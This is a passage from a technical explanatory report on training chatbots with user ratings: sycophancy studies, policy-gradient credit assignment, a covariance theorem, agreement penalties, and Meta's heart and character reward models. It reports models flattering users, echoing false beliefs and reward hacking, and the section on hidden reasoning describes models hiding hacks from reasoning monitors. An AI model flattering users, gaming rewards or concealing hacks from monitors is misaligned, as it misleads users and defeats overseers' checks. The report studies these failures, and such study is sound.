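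Replacing users with paid annotators doesn't solve the problem. The paid annotators in the 2023 study couldn't check the facts either, and they sometimes preferred a persuasive falsehood. Written guidelines can also reward too much agreement, even when they sound sensible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose criteria stressed values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The model agreed with users inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the criteria played those values down. The researchers had chosen values they expected to encourage flattery, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

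A chatbot can flatter users even if its raters didn't want flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training on three measures of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and excessive validation in personal advice. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were at least 92% of their scores afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Sharma and colleagues (2023) also noted some sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning. However, the models in the 2026 study learned from published preference data, so the results don't show how much sycophancy thumbs ratings from a live product would add.

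Researchers may also be too quick to call a response sycophantic. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy, such as by asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer or having the user claim a certain background. None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the responses. They recommend a term such as "agreeableness bias" when researchers haven't measured this.

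Cheng and colleagues partly fill that gap by asking people what they thought of the adviser. Participants often called the supportive chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the preprint reports that they mentioned objectivity about as often for one chatbot as for the other. People who don't recognise flattery can't give it a lower rating. Asking how they perceive a response therefore helps explain their ratings, but it can't establish whether the advice was good.

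### How much approval is worth as evidence

A developer can express the value of a thumbs-up as a ratio:

odds that a response helped, after a thumbs-up = odds before × (approval rate of helpful responses / approval rate of unhelpful responses).

Suppose that 70% of a chatbot's responses are helpful. If users can check the answers, they might approve of 90% of the helpful responses and 15% of the unhelpful ones. A helpful response is then 6 times as likely to get a thumbs-up as an unhelpful one, and a thumbs-up raises the probability that a response is helpful from 70% to 93%. If users can't check the answers, they might approve of 90% of the helpful responses and 80% of the unhelpful ones. A helpful response is then only about 1.1 times as likely to get a thumbs-up, which raises the probability to just 72%.

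The ratio can also fall below 1. If users approve of 60% of helpful responses and 80% of unhelpful ones, because the helpful ones contain unwelcome truths, the chance that a response helped falls to 64% after a thumbs-up. The imagined quarrels may be such a case, since participants gave higher ratings to the advice that outsiders would have rejected. Collecting more ratings of this kind would make a developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

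## One score for a whole response

A thumbs-up applies to the whole response, even when the user has checked the answer. The response may contain a correct fact, a compliment, a bulleted list and an offer of further help, and the user may have cared about only one of these. Credit assignment means working out which part earned the reward. The usual training step is a whole-response update, which applies one score to every word without any credit assignment.

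### The update, token by token

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. For a prompt x and a response made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Training has to find the change in the model's parameters that raises the average reward fastest. That direction is the gradient, written ∇. The average reward is Σ p(y) R(y), and the gradient of p(y) equals p(y) ∇ log p(y), which gives

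∇(average reward) = average of [(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)].

This is the policy gradient, where "policy" means a model's way of choosing actions. R is the reward for the whole response, and b is a baseline, often the average reward. Subtracting b doesn't change the average step, because probabilities add up to 1 and so Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇1 = 0. It does make the steps less erratic, and when b is the average reward, R − b is negative for below-average responses.

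The rating enters this formula only through R − b, which multiplies every term of the sum equally, no matter which words the user liked.

A user might ask for the capital of Australia, get the answer "Great question! It's Canberra." and give it a thumbs-up, which counts as 1. If the average score is 0.6, R − b is 0.4 for every token. With a thumbs-down, which counts as 0, it would be −0.6 for every token, including "Canberra".

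The same factor produces larger changes at some positions than at others. At each position the model computes a number called a logit for every possible token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The push on the chosen token's logit is (R − b)(1 − p), where p is the probability that the token had. If R − b is 0.4, and the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 97% but the opening "Great" only 10%, the pushes are 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The compliment gets thirty times the push of the fact because it was less probable.

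More ratings can correct this. Imagine ten users who ask the same question and all give a thumbs-up, when only one response opens with "Great". That response raises the logit of "Great" by 0.36. Each of the other nine lowers it by (R − b)p = 0.04, which adds up to 0.36, so the pushes cancel. In general, the average push on a token at a given position is

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the token − average reward without it).

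Credit assignment therefore happens only through comparison across responses, and the comparison finds whatever goes together with good ratings, for whatever reason.

Some methods give different tokens different amounts of credit. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial response, and uses the prediction as a baseline that changes from token to token. A token that raises the predicted reward then gets more credit. But the second network is trained on the same whole-response scores, so it too can learn only associations between text and scores. The KL penalty can also differ between tokens, but it measures distance from the starting model and doesn't depend on the user's reasons for the score.

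The problem gets worse as responses get longer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which explains how the company trained a coding model, describes attempts at a task that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error message and may still finish the job, so one bad call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. To address this, Cursor added short written hints at the point of the mistake. A user's thumbs-up for the finished program has the same problem, because it rates all the steps at once.

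### How much one rating can reveal

Information theory puts a limit on what a rating can contribute. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a share q of the marks is positive, each mark carries at most

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating carries 1 bit of information if both are equally likely, and 0.47 bits if 90% of ratings are thumbs-up. The heart reaction on Meta AI, which about 0.1% of messages receive, carries 0.011 bits per message, so it takes nearly 90 messages to supply as much information as one thumbs rating with equal odds. Most of that information comes from the messages that receive a heart, since the absence of one is almost certain.

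A typical response has hundreds of tokens. Identifying which one of 300 tokens led to a rating would take log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits of information. Users more often react to something spread over the whole response, such as its tone, which is harder to identify than a single token.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides much less than 1 bit of information about any particular feature of a response. If half of all responses flatter the user, and 60% of those get a thumbs-up compared with 40% of the rest, each rating provides only about 0.03 bits about whether the response was flattering. Developers compensate by collecting many ratings, and a million can establish quite small differences between responses. The ratings still don't record why users preferred one response to another.

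In their "proxy compression hypothesis", Wang and colleagues treat this loss of detail as a root cause of reward hacking. People judge responses by many criteria, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, but a reward reduces these to one number. Very different responses can then get the same score, as when a flawed grader can't tell a valid proof from a fabricated one. The score still reflects surface features such as length and deference, and training amplifies them because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

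The last step of that argument concerns how real networks learn. The exponential formula for the ideal solution has no term for effort, so a feature's growth depends only on the rewards and on what the starting model already does. The wrong features can still grow in the ideal solution.

### Three ways for the wrong feature to gain

The simplest reason is that raters like the feature. Suppose that half of a model's responses are correct and half are flattering, independently of each other. Correctness adds 0.3 to the chance of a thumbs-up, and flattery adds 0.2. If that chance is the reward, the ideal solution changes the odds of each feature separately:

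new odds = old odds × exp(β × bonus).

At β = 10, the odds that a response is correct rise by a factor of exp(3), or about 20, and the odds that it contains flattery rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7. The share of correct responses goes from 50% to 95%, and the share with flattery from 50% to 88%. Most responses end up with both features, even though users cared more about correctness. If users can barely check the facts, so that correctness adds only 0.02, the share of correct responses rises only to 55%, while the share with flattery still reaches 88%.

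| Response | Before training | After, if users can check | After, if they barely can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 25% | 84% | 48% |
| Correct, not flattering | 25% | 11% | 7% |
| Wrong and flattering | 25% | 4% | 40% |
| Wrong, not flattering | 25% | 1% | 5% |

Wrong but flattering answers almost disappear in one case and become much more common in the other. Flattery adds the same bonus to the score in both cases, but in the latter, correctness adds too little to outweigh it.

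Training can also make a feature more common because it accompanies something that users like. Suppose the same model uses a bulleted list in 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its incorrect ones, and raters don't care about lists. Training that raises correctness from 50% to 95% also raises the share of responses with a list from 50% to 77% (0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20%).

In this ideal case, lists spread only because correct answers do. The share of correct answers with a list stays at 80%, so lists can't appear in more than 80% of all responses. A real network may instead learn to favor lists themselves. Responses with lists are rated higher by 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18, and a network that gave the list itself an 18-point bonus would use lists in 86% of its responses, including wrong answers that used to be plain paragraphs. Lists are fairly harmless, but a confident tone could spread in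 the same way, and users rely on tone to judge how much to trust an answer.

Chance is the remaining source of misleading correlations. Suppose a developer has 100 rated responses and checks 1,000 features that have no connection with the ratings. By the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, about 50 of them will correlate with the ratings anyway, roughly half positively and half negatively. A network can learn such correlations even if the developer never checks for them, because it can respond to any regularity in its training data.

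More ratings shrink the effects but don't reduce the number of features that pass the 5% test. The table assumes that half of the responses have the feature, that half get a thumbs-up, and that training treats the apparent bonus as real, with β = 10.

| Rated responses | Apparent bonus needed to pass the test | Feature after training, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 88% |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 55% |
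| 1,000,000 | 0.2 points | 50.5% |

With only 100 ratings, a meaningless feature can, by chance, be as strongly associated with high ratings as flattery is. Chance hardly matters for common features when there are a million ratings, but it can still matter for features found only in answers on obscure subjects or in little-used languages.

More data fixes only this third fault. A million ratings would measure users' taste for flattery more precisely and confirm that responses with lists do better by 18 points, but they wouldn't show whether users like the lists themselves. A developer could test that by showing randomly chosen users the same answer with and without a list. That experiment wouldn't help with flattery, because users do like it.

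### When a feature becomes more common

The first two cases are instances of a theorem by Shapira and colleagues. It concerns covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. For two quantities g and w, it is the average of g × w minus the average of g times the average of w. Let g be 1 when a response has a feature and 0 when it doesn't. Then, for any prompt,

new frequency − old frequency = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z,

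where Z is the average of exp(β × reward), and all the averages are over the starting model's responses. Since Z is always positive, a feature becomes more common exactly when it covaries with exp(β × reward) in what the model already writes.

The proof starts from the ideal solution, which reweights each response by exp(β × reward) / Z. The feature's new frequency is therefore the average of g × exp(β × reward), divided by Z. Subtracting the old frequency, which is the average of g, leaves the covariance of g and exp(β × reward), divided by Z.

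The theorem applies even when the reward doesn't depend directly on the feature. In the example with lists, exp(β × reward) is about 20 times as large for correct answers as for incorrect ones. Lists are more common in correct answers, so they covary with exp(β × reward). The formula gives a rise of 27 percentage points in the share of answers with lists, from 50% to 77%.

When optimisation is weak, the formula simplifies. For a feature with frequency f, the change is approximately

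β × f(1 − f) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it).

This approximation has the same form as the average push on a token. At β = 0.1, it predicts that flattery will rise by 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.2, or half a percentage point, which matches the exact answer. At β = 10, it predicts a rise of 50 percentage points, but the true rise is 38, so it is useful mainly for the direction of the first step.

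The factor f(1 − f) is largest when half of the model's responses have the feature and almost zero when nearly all or nearly none do. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model which is confident of its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is largely safe from this effect. That holds for the change in percentage points, but a rare feature can still grow fast in relative terms. With the same bonus as flattery, a verbal tic would go from 1% of responses to 7% at β = 10. Such a change would be easy to notice in a product with millions of users, as with the creature words in OpenAI's models.

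Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction of change, because when β is large, exp(β × reward) gives enormous weight to a few top-scoring responses. In an example like those Shapira and colleagues construct, half of the responses agree with the user and have reward 1. The other half disagree and have reward 0, except for 1% of these, which are so good that they have reward 3. Agreement rises from 50% to 70% at β = 1, then falls below 1% at β = 5. If the rare top-scoring responses agree with the user instead, agreement can fall at first and then rise. A trial run with weak optimisation therefore doesn't establish which features will become more common under strong optimisation.

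Best-of-n selection follows a similar rule. If U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given one, the change in the feature's frequency is n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹). This formula is exact for best-of-n selection, whereas reinforcement learning only approximates the exponential solution.

### Testing the theorem on agreement

Shapira and colleagues focus mainly on one feature, agreement with a user's false belief. To test how often rewards favour it, they added cues such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" to factual questions. In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with public reward models of roughly 0.4 billion to 7 billion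 parameters.

On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all the reward models, regardless of size. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer than when the user suggested an answer.

The researchers next tested whether this gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They applied best-of-n selection to responses from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. As n grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

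These results fit the theorem, though the best-of-n test was fairly easy to pass because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. The measured gap may also partly reflect style. Responses written under instructions to be supportive may sound warmer or more assured, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. The reward, which was trained on human judgements, favoured the correction on most prompts where a user was mistaken, but favoured agreement on a large minority.

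The reward models in these experiments were trained on comparisons between responses, which tie the reward to raters' taste less directly than one might expect. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap depends on the average log-odds of winning, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. If nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 70% of the time, and the tenth loses 99.99% of the time, agreement wins 63% of comparisons but gets a lower average reward than correction. When the reward is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, the gap is the difference in approval.

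User ratings may favour agreement more strongly than paid comparisons do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, as with every thumbs-up from a user. They reason that someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it, whereas an independent annotator often won't hold that belief. They didn't test the conjecture, but it fits the strong preference for agreement on moral and personal matters among Chatbot Arena voters, who judge responses to their own prompts.

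### A penalty for agreement

If the reward favours a known fault, a developer can subtract something from it. For prompts that contain a false belief, Shapira and colleagues propose the corrected reward

r − λA,

where A is 1 if the response endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. They also work out how large λ has to be. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β × reward) among the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ the average among the rest. Then

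λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that is negative. With this penalty, training leaves agreement exactly as common as it was in the starting model. Of all the models that don't increase agreement, the result is the closest, in KL divergence, to what training would have produced without the penalty. In this sense, it changes as little as possible.

In the earlier example, the formula gives λ = 0.2 for flattery, which equals its bonus. Flattery stays at 50%, and correctness still rises to 95%.

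A penalty works less well on a feature that accompanies something good. A penalty of about 0.12 would keep lists at 50%, but correctness would then reach only 91%, because the penalty also falls on correct answers that contain a list. An agreement penalty could also reduce correctness if it fell on prompts where the user was right, so it has to be limited to false beliefs.

That requirement is hard to meet because the developer needs to know which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it, and users often imply their beliefs without stating them. Shapira and colleagues point out that neutrality can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement. Training against an imperfect detector also rewards responses that agree in ways the detector misses, which recreates the original problem with a new proxy.

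Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation in practice, so they also offer a single penalty for all prompts. This holds average agreement steady, but agreement may still rise on some prompts. Neither version removes the sycophancy that the starting model already has, and Yang and colleagues found that this made up most of the sycophancy in the models they tested.

Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty mathematically but don't train a model with it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. No one has tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one. The penalty also deals only with faults that someone has already identified, since a developer can't write a detector for a tic they haven't noticed.

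### Ratings that come one at a time

A rating depends partly on things other than the response. Someone who asks for a wedding toast, for example, may be in a better mood than someone who asks about an unpaid tax bill. We can split the chance of a thumbs-up into a part c(x) that depends only on the prompt and a part q that depends on the response.

If training compares several responses to one prompt, the prompt's part cancels. With the average reward of the group as the baseline,

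(c + q) − (c + average q) = q − average q.

The constant c also cancels in the exponential formula, because exp(βc) multiplies the probability of every response to the prompt and disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

A user rates a single response, so raw ratings contain no such group. Suppose the model has two common responses to each request, A and B, and users slightly prefer A.

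| | Thumbs-up for A | Thumbs-up for B |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding toast | 95% | 85% |
| Tax bill | 45% | 35% |

For both requests, A is 5 points above the prompt's average and B is 5 points below it. KTO instead trains directly on labelled responses. With equal weights for good and bad labels, it pushes a response's probability up if the response gets more thumbs-up than thumbs-down, and down otherwise. It will therefore push both toasts up and both tax answers down. Some of the probability taken from the tax answers may go to responses that no user has rated.

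KTO's reference point doesn't solve this, because it tracks how far the model has moved overall, not what is normal for each prompt. Giving good labels more weight moves the dividing line away from 50%, but prompts about toasts and prompts about tax bills still share the same line.

Fresh ratings would lessen the problem. If the model keeps writing new responses and users keep rating them, the policy gradient's pushes from c(x) average out to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does no harm, so they add noise but no bias. With a stored log, the pushes may not cancel, especially if an older model wrote the responses. For example, suppose the old model put emoji in 60% of its toasts, the new one does so in 20%, and users don't care either way. Because nearly every toast in the log has a thumbs-up, KTO will train the new model to imitate the old toasts, including their use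 of emoji.

This is another reason to be cautious about KTO's good results with labels taken from comparisons. In those labels, "good" meant better than another response to the same prompt, which largely removed the prompt's effect before training began. A user's thumbs-up doesn't involve such a comparison, so it can still reflect the prompt.

A user-signal model can get around the problem by predicting ratings for several responses to the same prompt. If it has learned that people who ask for wedding toasts rate generously, it will add the same amount to each prediction, so the effect cancels out when the responses are compared. Effects that vary with the response, such as users' tendency to leave clarifying questions unrated, don't cancel out.

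### Reasoning the user never saw

Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the product may hide it or show only a summary. To the update, the reasoning is simply the first part of one long response:

log p(reasoning, answer | x) = log p(reasoning | x) + log p(answer | x, reasoning).

If the developer applies the update to the whole text, R − b multiplies both terms. A thumbs-up for the answer then also reinforces the reasoning before it.

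The covariance theorem covers such features as well. Suppose reasoning about what the user would like to hear precedes 80% of flattering answers and 20% of the others. If training raises the share of flattering answers from 50% to 88%, the share of answers preceded by this reasoning rises from 50% to 73%, even though no rater has read it. Similarly, reasoning that expresses doubt will become rarer if it tends to lead to hedged answers and users dislike hedging.

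*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes a related argument about AI agents that get rewards for completing tasks and penalties when a monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. It shows why optimisation can favour motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a convenient conclusion) even when the reward doesn't directly evaluate the reasoning. This is a theoretical argument about incentives, so it doesn't establish how large the effect would be in a chatbot trained on ratings.

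A developer could leave the reasoning tokens out of the update so that the rating doesn't directly affect the reasoning. But the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so a habit learned in the answer could still appear in the reasoning. The developer would also lose a way to improve the reasoning.

Training that puts direct pressure on a model's reasoning can make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing. Google estimated the effect of such training by analysing an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning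 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google also looked at a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. Hack-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the first run. Ratings from users who see only the answer are more like the second run, so the result is some evidence that spillover into hidden reasoning can be weak. But it comes from one small run, and reasoning can change in ways that a count of hack-related wording would miss. A product that displays the reasoning is closer to the first run, because a user who reads there that the model thinks they are mistaken can give a thumbs-down for that alone.

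## What a model trained to predict ratings learns

A user-signal model can cancel out the effect of a prompt by scoring several responses to it, but the quality of those scores depends on what the model has learned about the responses. Meta's reports on its assistant and its AI characters describe what such models learned from real users.

### A model that predicts hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts because they are clearly positive and, of the ratings the team compared, were most strongly linked to users coming back. The researchers read through the training data and found that hearts typically went to encouraging messages, messages that ended a conversation on a good note, and factual answers that users took to be correct. Hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bonded with the chatbot.

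The model learned tone much better than facts. The responses it scored highly were often warm farewells, such as one that ended "Take care of yourself and know you're loved." It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, as one would expect if users send a heart to any answer they believe. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this helped only slightly.

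On 5,000 later conversations, the model scored 0.85 on a standard test, which measures the chance that a randomly chosen message with a heart gets a higher score than one without. Guessing would give 0.5. However, a model can do well on this test without looking at the response. Suppose a tenth of all messages came from companionship chats and received 80% of the hearts. A model that only recognised companionship chats would also score 0.85.

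The team separately tested whether a model trained on single responses can learn to compare them. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one response from each pair, and labelled it good if it had won and bad if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two responses than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. As in the KTO experiments, though, the labels came from comparisons, so the results are weaker evidence about users' clicks.

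### The test on live users

Han and colleagues then used the heart model as a reward. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The helpfulness and safety rewards, which came from models trained on annotators' judgements, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product.

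| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live rate of hearts, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% rise means only about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The test was large enough to detect this rise, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 37%. The result for the moderate version was much less conclusive, with an interval of 1% to 19%.

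The team reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret, because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. The baseline and aggressive versions' average scores differ by 0.25. For two responses that far apart, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators will prefer the lower-scoring one 44% of the time. For the moderate version's gap of 0.07, it predicts 48%. The average loss was therefore modest, though losses could have been larger on some kinds of request.

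The most visible change was in tone. Both versions trained on hearts wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, but their responses stayed within 2% of the baseline length. They also ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

Some of the lost follow-up questions were more useful than routine offers of further help, which a model could improve by dropping. When a user said their day was going badly, the baseline response ended by asking what was on their mind, while the response with the higher heart score offered reassurance and a list of resources.

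The farewells are harder to defend. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, probably because satisfied users often send a heart as they leave, which is also when the chatbot says goodbye. The farewell accompanies the satisfaction but doesn't cause it, as with the bulleted lists and correct answers in the earlier example. Training still made farewells more common, even where they made no sense. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in every message, especially when the user's prompts were unclear. One listed response answers a greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day and closing the conversation.

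Farewells can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If messages with "bye" had kept their twofold advantage, the rise in their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by about 2%, but hearts rose by 28%. The warmer tone probably accounts for most of the gain. The rise in "bye" was a useful warning because it was easy to count.

Han and colleagues saw repetitive goodbyes only in the aggressive version, and recommend trying several weights to find how far training can safely go. They also suggest, but did not test, rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. In their experiment, each reward had its own set of prompts, so an unhelpful response to one of the heart prompts could still earn the full reward.

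### A good forecast and a bad target

The same heart model was very good at forecasting how the rate of hearts would change when a version of the chatbot went live. The team had ten earlier versions answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the predicted chance of a heart for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be strong. This is also a better test than the one on single messages, because all the versions answered the same prompts, so a model that recognised only the type of conversation would have given them equal scores.

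A model can forecast this well and still be a bad training target. The ten versions had not been trained to raise its scores, so any mistakes it made were about equally common in all of them and cancelled out when the team compared averages. Training a language model on those scores reinforces the responses that the rating model overrates, so the mistakes no longer cancel out.

Suppose a model predicts hearts perfectly except on untimely farewells. It predicts that these earn 2 hearts per 1,000 messages, but they earn none. Other messages earn 1 heart per 1,000, or 1.1 in a more cheerful version of the chatbot.

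| | Untimely farewells | Predicted hearts per 1,000 | Actual hearts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 1% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| More cheerful version | 1% | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Version trained on the predictions | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

For the cheerful version, the model forecasts a rise of about 10%, which almost exactly matches the real rise. For the version trained on the predictions, it forecasts a rise of about half, but the real rate falls by about half. Comparing the first two versions would not have revealed this problem.

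Meta's model still predicted hearts mostly accurately when it was used as a reward. For the aggressive version, the average predicted score rose by 33% and live hearts rose by 28%. For the moderate version, the figures were 18% and 9.7%. Both predictions were a little too high, but within the margin of error.

The connection between hearts and good responses weakened. The correlation of 0.95 compares predicted hearts with actual hearts, so it does not measure that connection. Even a model that predicted hearts perfectly would have favoured warm, agreeable messages over a correct answer that nobody gave a heart. Han and colleagues advise developers to use the score alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, since on its own it mainly captures a positive tone. They also warn that some signals are much harder to predict than hearts, especially slow ones such as whether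 a user is still active weeks later.

### Four biases in the AI characters

Nie and colleagues worked on chatbot characters that people create and talk to for company or entertainment. In a small study, their models for predicting a thumbs-up and a continued conversation mostly matched their main reward model on which version of the chatbot was better. The team still judged such models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because it had found four biases that training could exploit.

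Delayed feedback causes one bias. Users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but give one to the concrete answer that follows, even though the question may have made that answer good. A model that predicts thumbs-up therefore learns to score long answers higher than clarifying questions. This is the same mistake as in the earlier example of a vague request, but in a real product.

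Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "have a good night" are common. The model learns to give higher scores to the pleasantries themselves, and Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Meta AI's badly timed goodbyes fit the same explanation, although that team was predicting hearts for a general assistant.

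The balance of positive and negative ratings also varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict ratings fairly well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the response. This does no harm when a developer compares responses to the same prompt, provided that the response can't change which use the model recognises. But if romantic chats earned unusually good ratings, for example, the model might score a flirtatious reply to an ordinary question highly just because it resembled a romantic chat.

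Comparing scores across different prompts is even riskier. Meta found that its main reward model gave systematically lower scores to longer conversations. When the team looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores, it got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The team now picks prompts where the scores of different responses vary most.

The remaining bias comes from the user's mood earlier in the conversation. A user who has been enjoying a chat for ten minutes is likely to rate almost any next reply well. The model learns to rely on signs of satisfaction in earlier messages and gives too little weight to the reply it is supposed to judge. As a result, it learns little that would help it choose between two replies in the same conversation.

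Nie and colleagues describe each of these biases in a few sentences and give no figures for their size. Their explanations are plausible, and the heart experiment independently supports the one about endings. But the report doesn't establish which bias is most harmful, or how much of each would remain in a larger or better-trained model.

### The failure of version 12

Meta released eight versions of the characters' language model between August 2024 and March 2025 and tested each one on randomly chosen users for a week. It measured breadth of engagement, based on how regularly people used the characters, and depth, the average amount of activity among those who used them. Before each release, it also calculated a win rate, the share of prompts for which a reward model rated the new version's response above the old one's. It did this separately for prompts from users and prompts from employees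 and contractors.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the best win rate on user traffic but the worst results with users. Its fall in depth barely exceeded the 2.7-point margin of error, but every other version in the table had gained. Nie and colleagues blame overfitting to the reward model. They say training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of response that the reward model scored unreliably.

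This is weaker evidence against user ratings than it may seem, because the main reward model learned from annotators' comparisons. Meta's report cites version 12 as one reason for keeping user-signal models out of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how much those models contributed to version 12, and Meta didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without them. The report also mentions heavy emoji use in version 12, but by its own count, 16.7% of that version's responses contained an emoji, compared with 20.2% for version 10.

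After this failure, the team decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. It reasoned that a modest win over the previous version is believable, while a very large one suggests that the chatbot is exploiting a weakness in the reward model. The report says that later versions stayed within the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. Elsewhere the report puts the limit at 70%, which fits the results better.

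The team also watches for disagreement between the two win rates, which looks like the more useful warning. The gap was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version in the table. But one failure isn't enough to set a threshold, and an error that both reward models shared would produce no gap.

### Limits on what the model can exploit

Meta uses predicted ratings only to help rank candidate responses. This limits the damage when a prediction is too high, because the chosen response must be one of a few that an existing model wrote. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, each update can move the chatbot further towards whatever the user-signal model overrates.

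The team also tracks stylistic features such as length, lists, emoji and stock phrases. It compares how often each feature appears in preferred and rejected responses, and in the candidates that selection keeps and those it discards. It then measures the chatbot's output after each stage of training to see where a feature has increased sharply. When annotators compare two responses, Meta filters out pairs that differ too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model has less opportunity to learn those features.

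Such tracking showed that the characters overused "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", each at a rate of 3% to 4%. Meta wrote a program to remove repetitive phrases from training examples and the conversations used as prompts, and the phrases' frequency in live traffic fell by 60%. Like the penalty for agreement, this filtering works only on features that someone has already noticed.

Hiding a feature from the reward model may not stop the language model from learning to use it more. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted every emoji from responses before the reward model scored them, so that it couldn't reward emoji directly. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

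The researchers attribute the rise to the conversations that served as prompts. Language models imitate the style of earlier messages, so a chatbot tends to add emoji when the conversation already contains them. Another possible explanation follows from the covariance theorem. If emoji usually appear in warm, enthusiastic responses, and the reward model scores warmth highly, training will make emoji more common even though the reward model's input contains none. A run with the emoji also removed from the earlier messages would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't report one. In either case, a developer who deletes a feature from the reward model's input can't assume the feature will stop spreading.

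### Surface features that win votes

Outside researchers can use public voting sites to look for features that a model might learn from user ratings. Voters on Chatbot Arena compare two anonymous chatbots, but much like users who rate answers, they judge responses to their own questions and follow no detailed guidelines.

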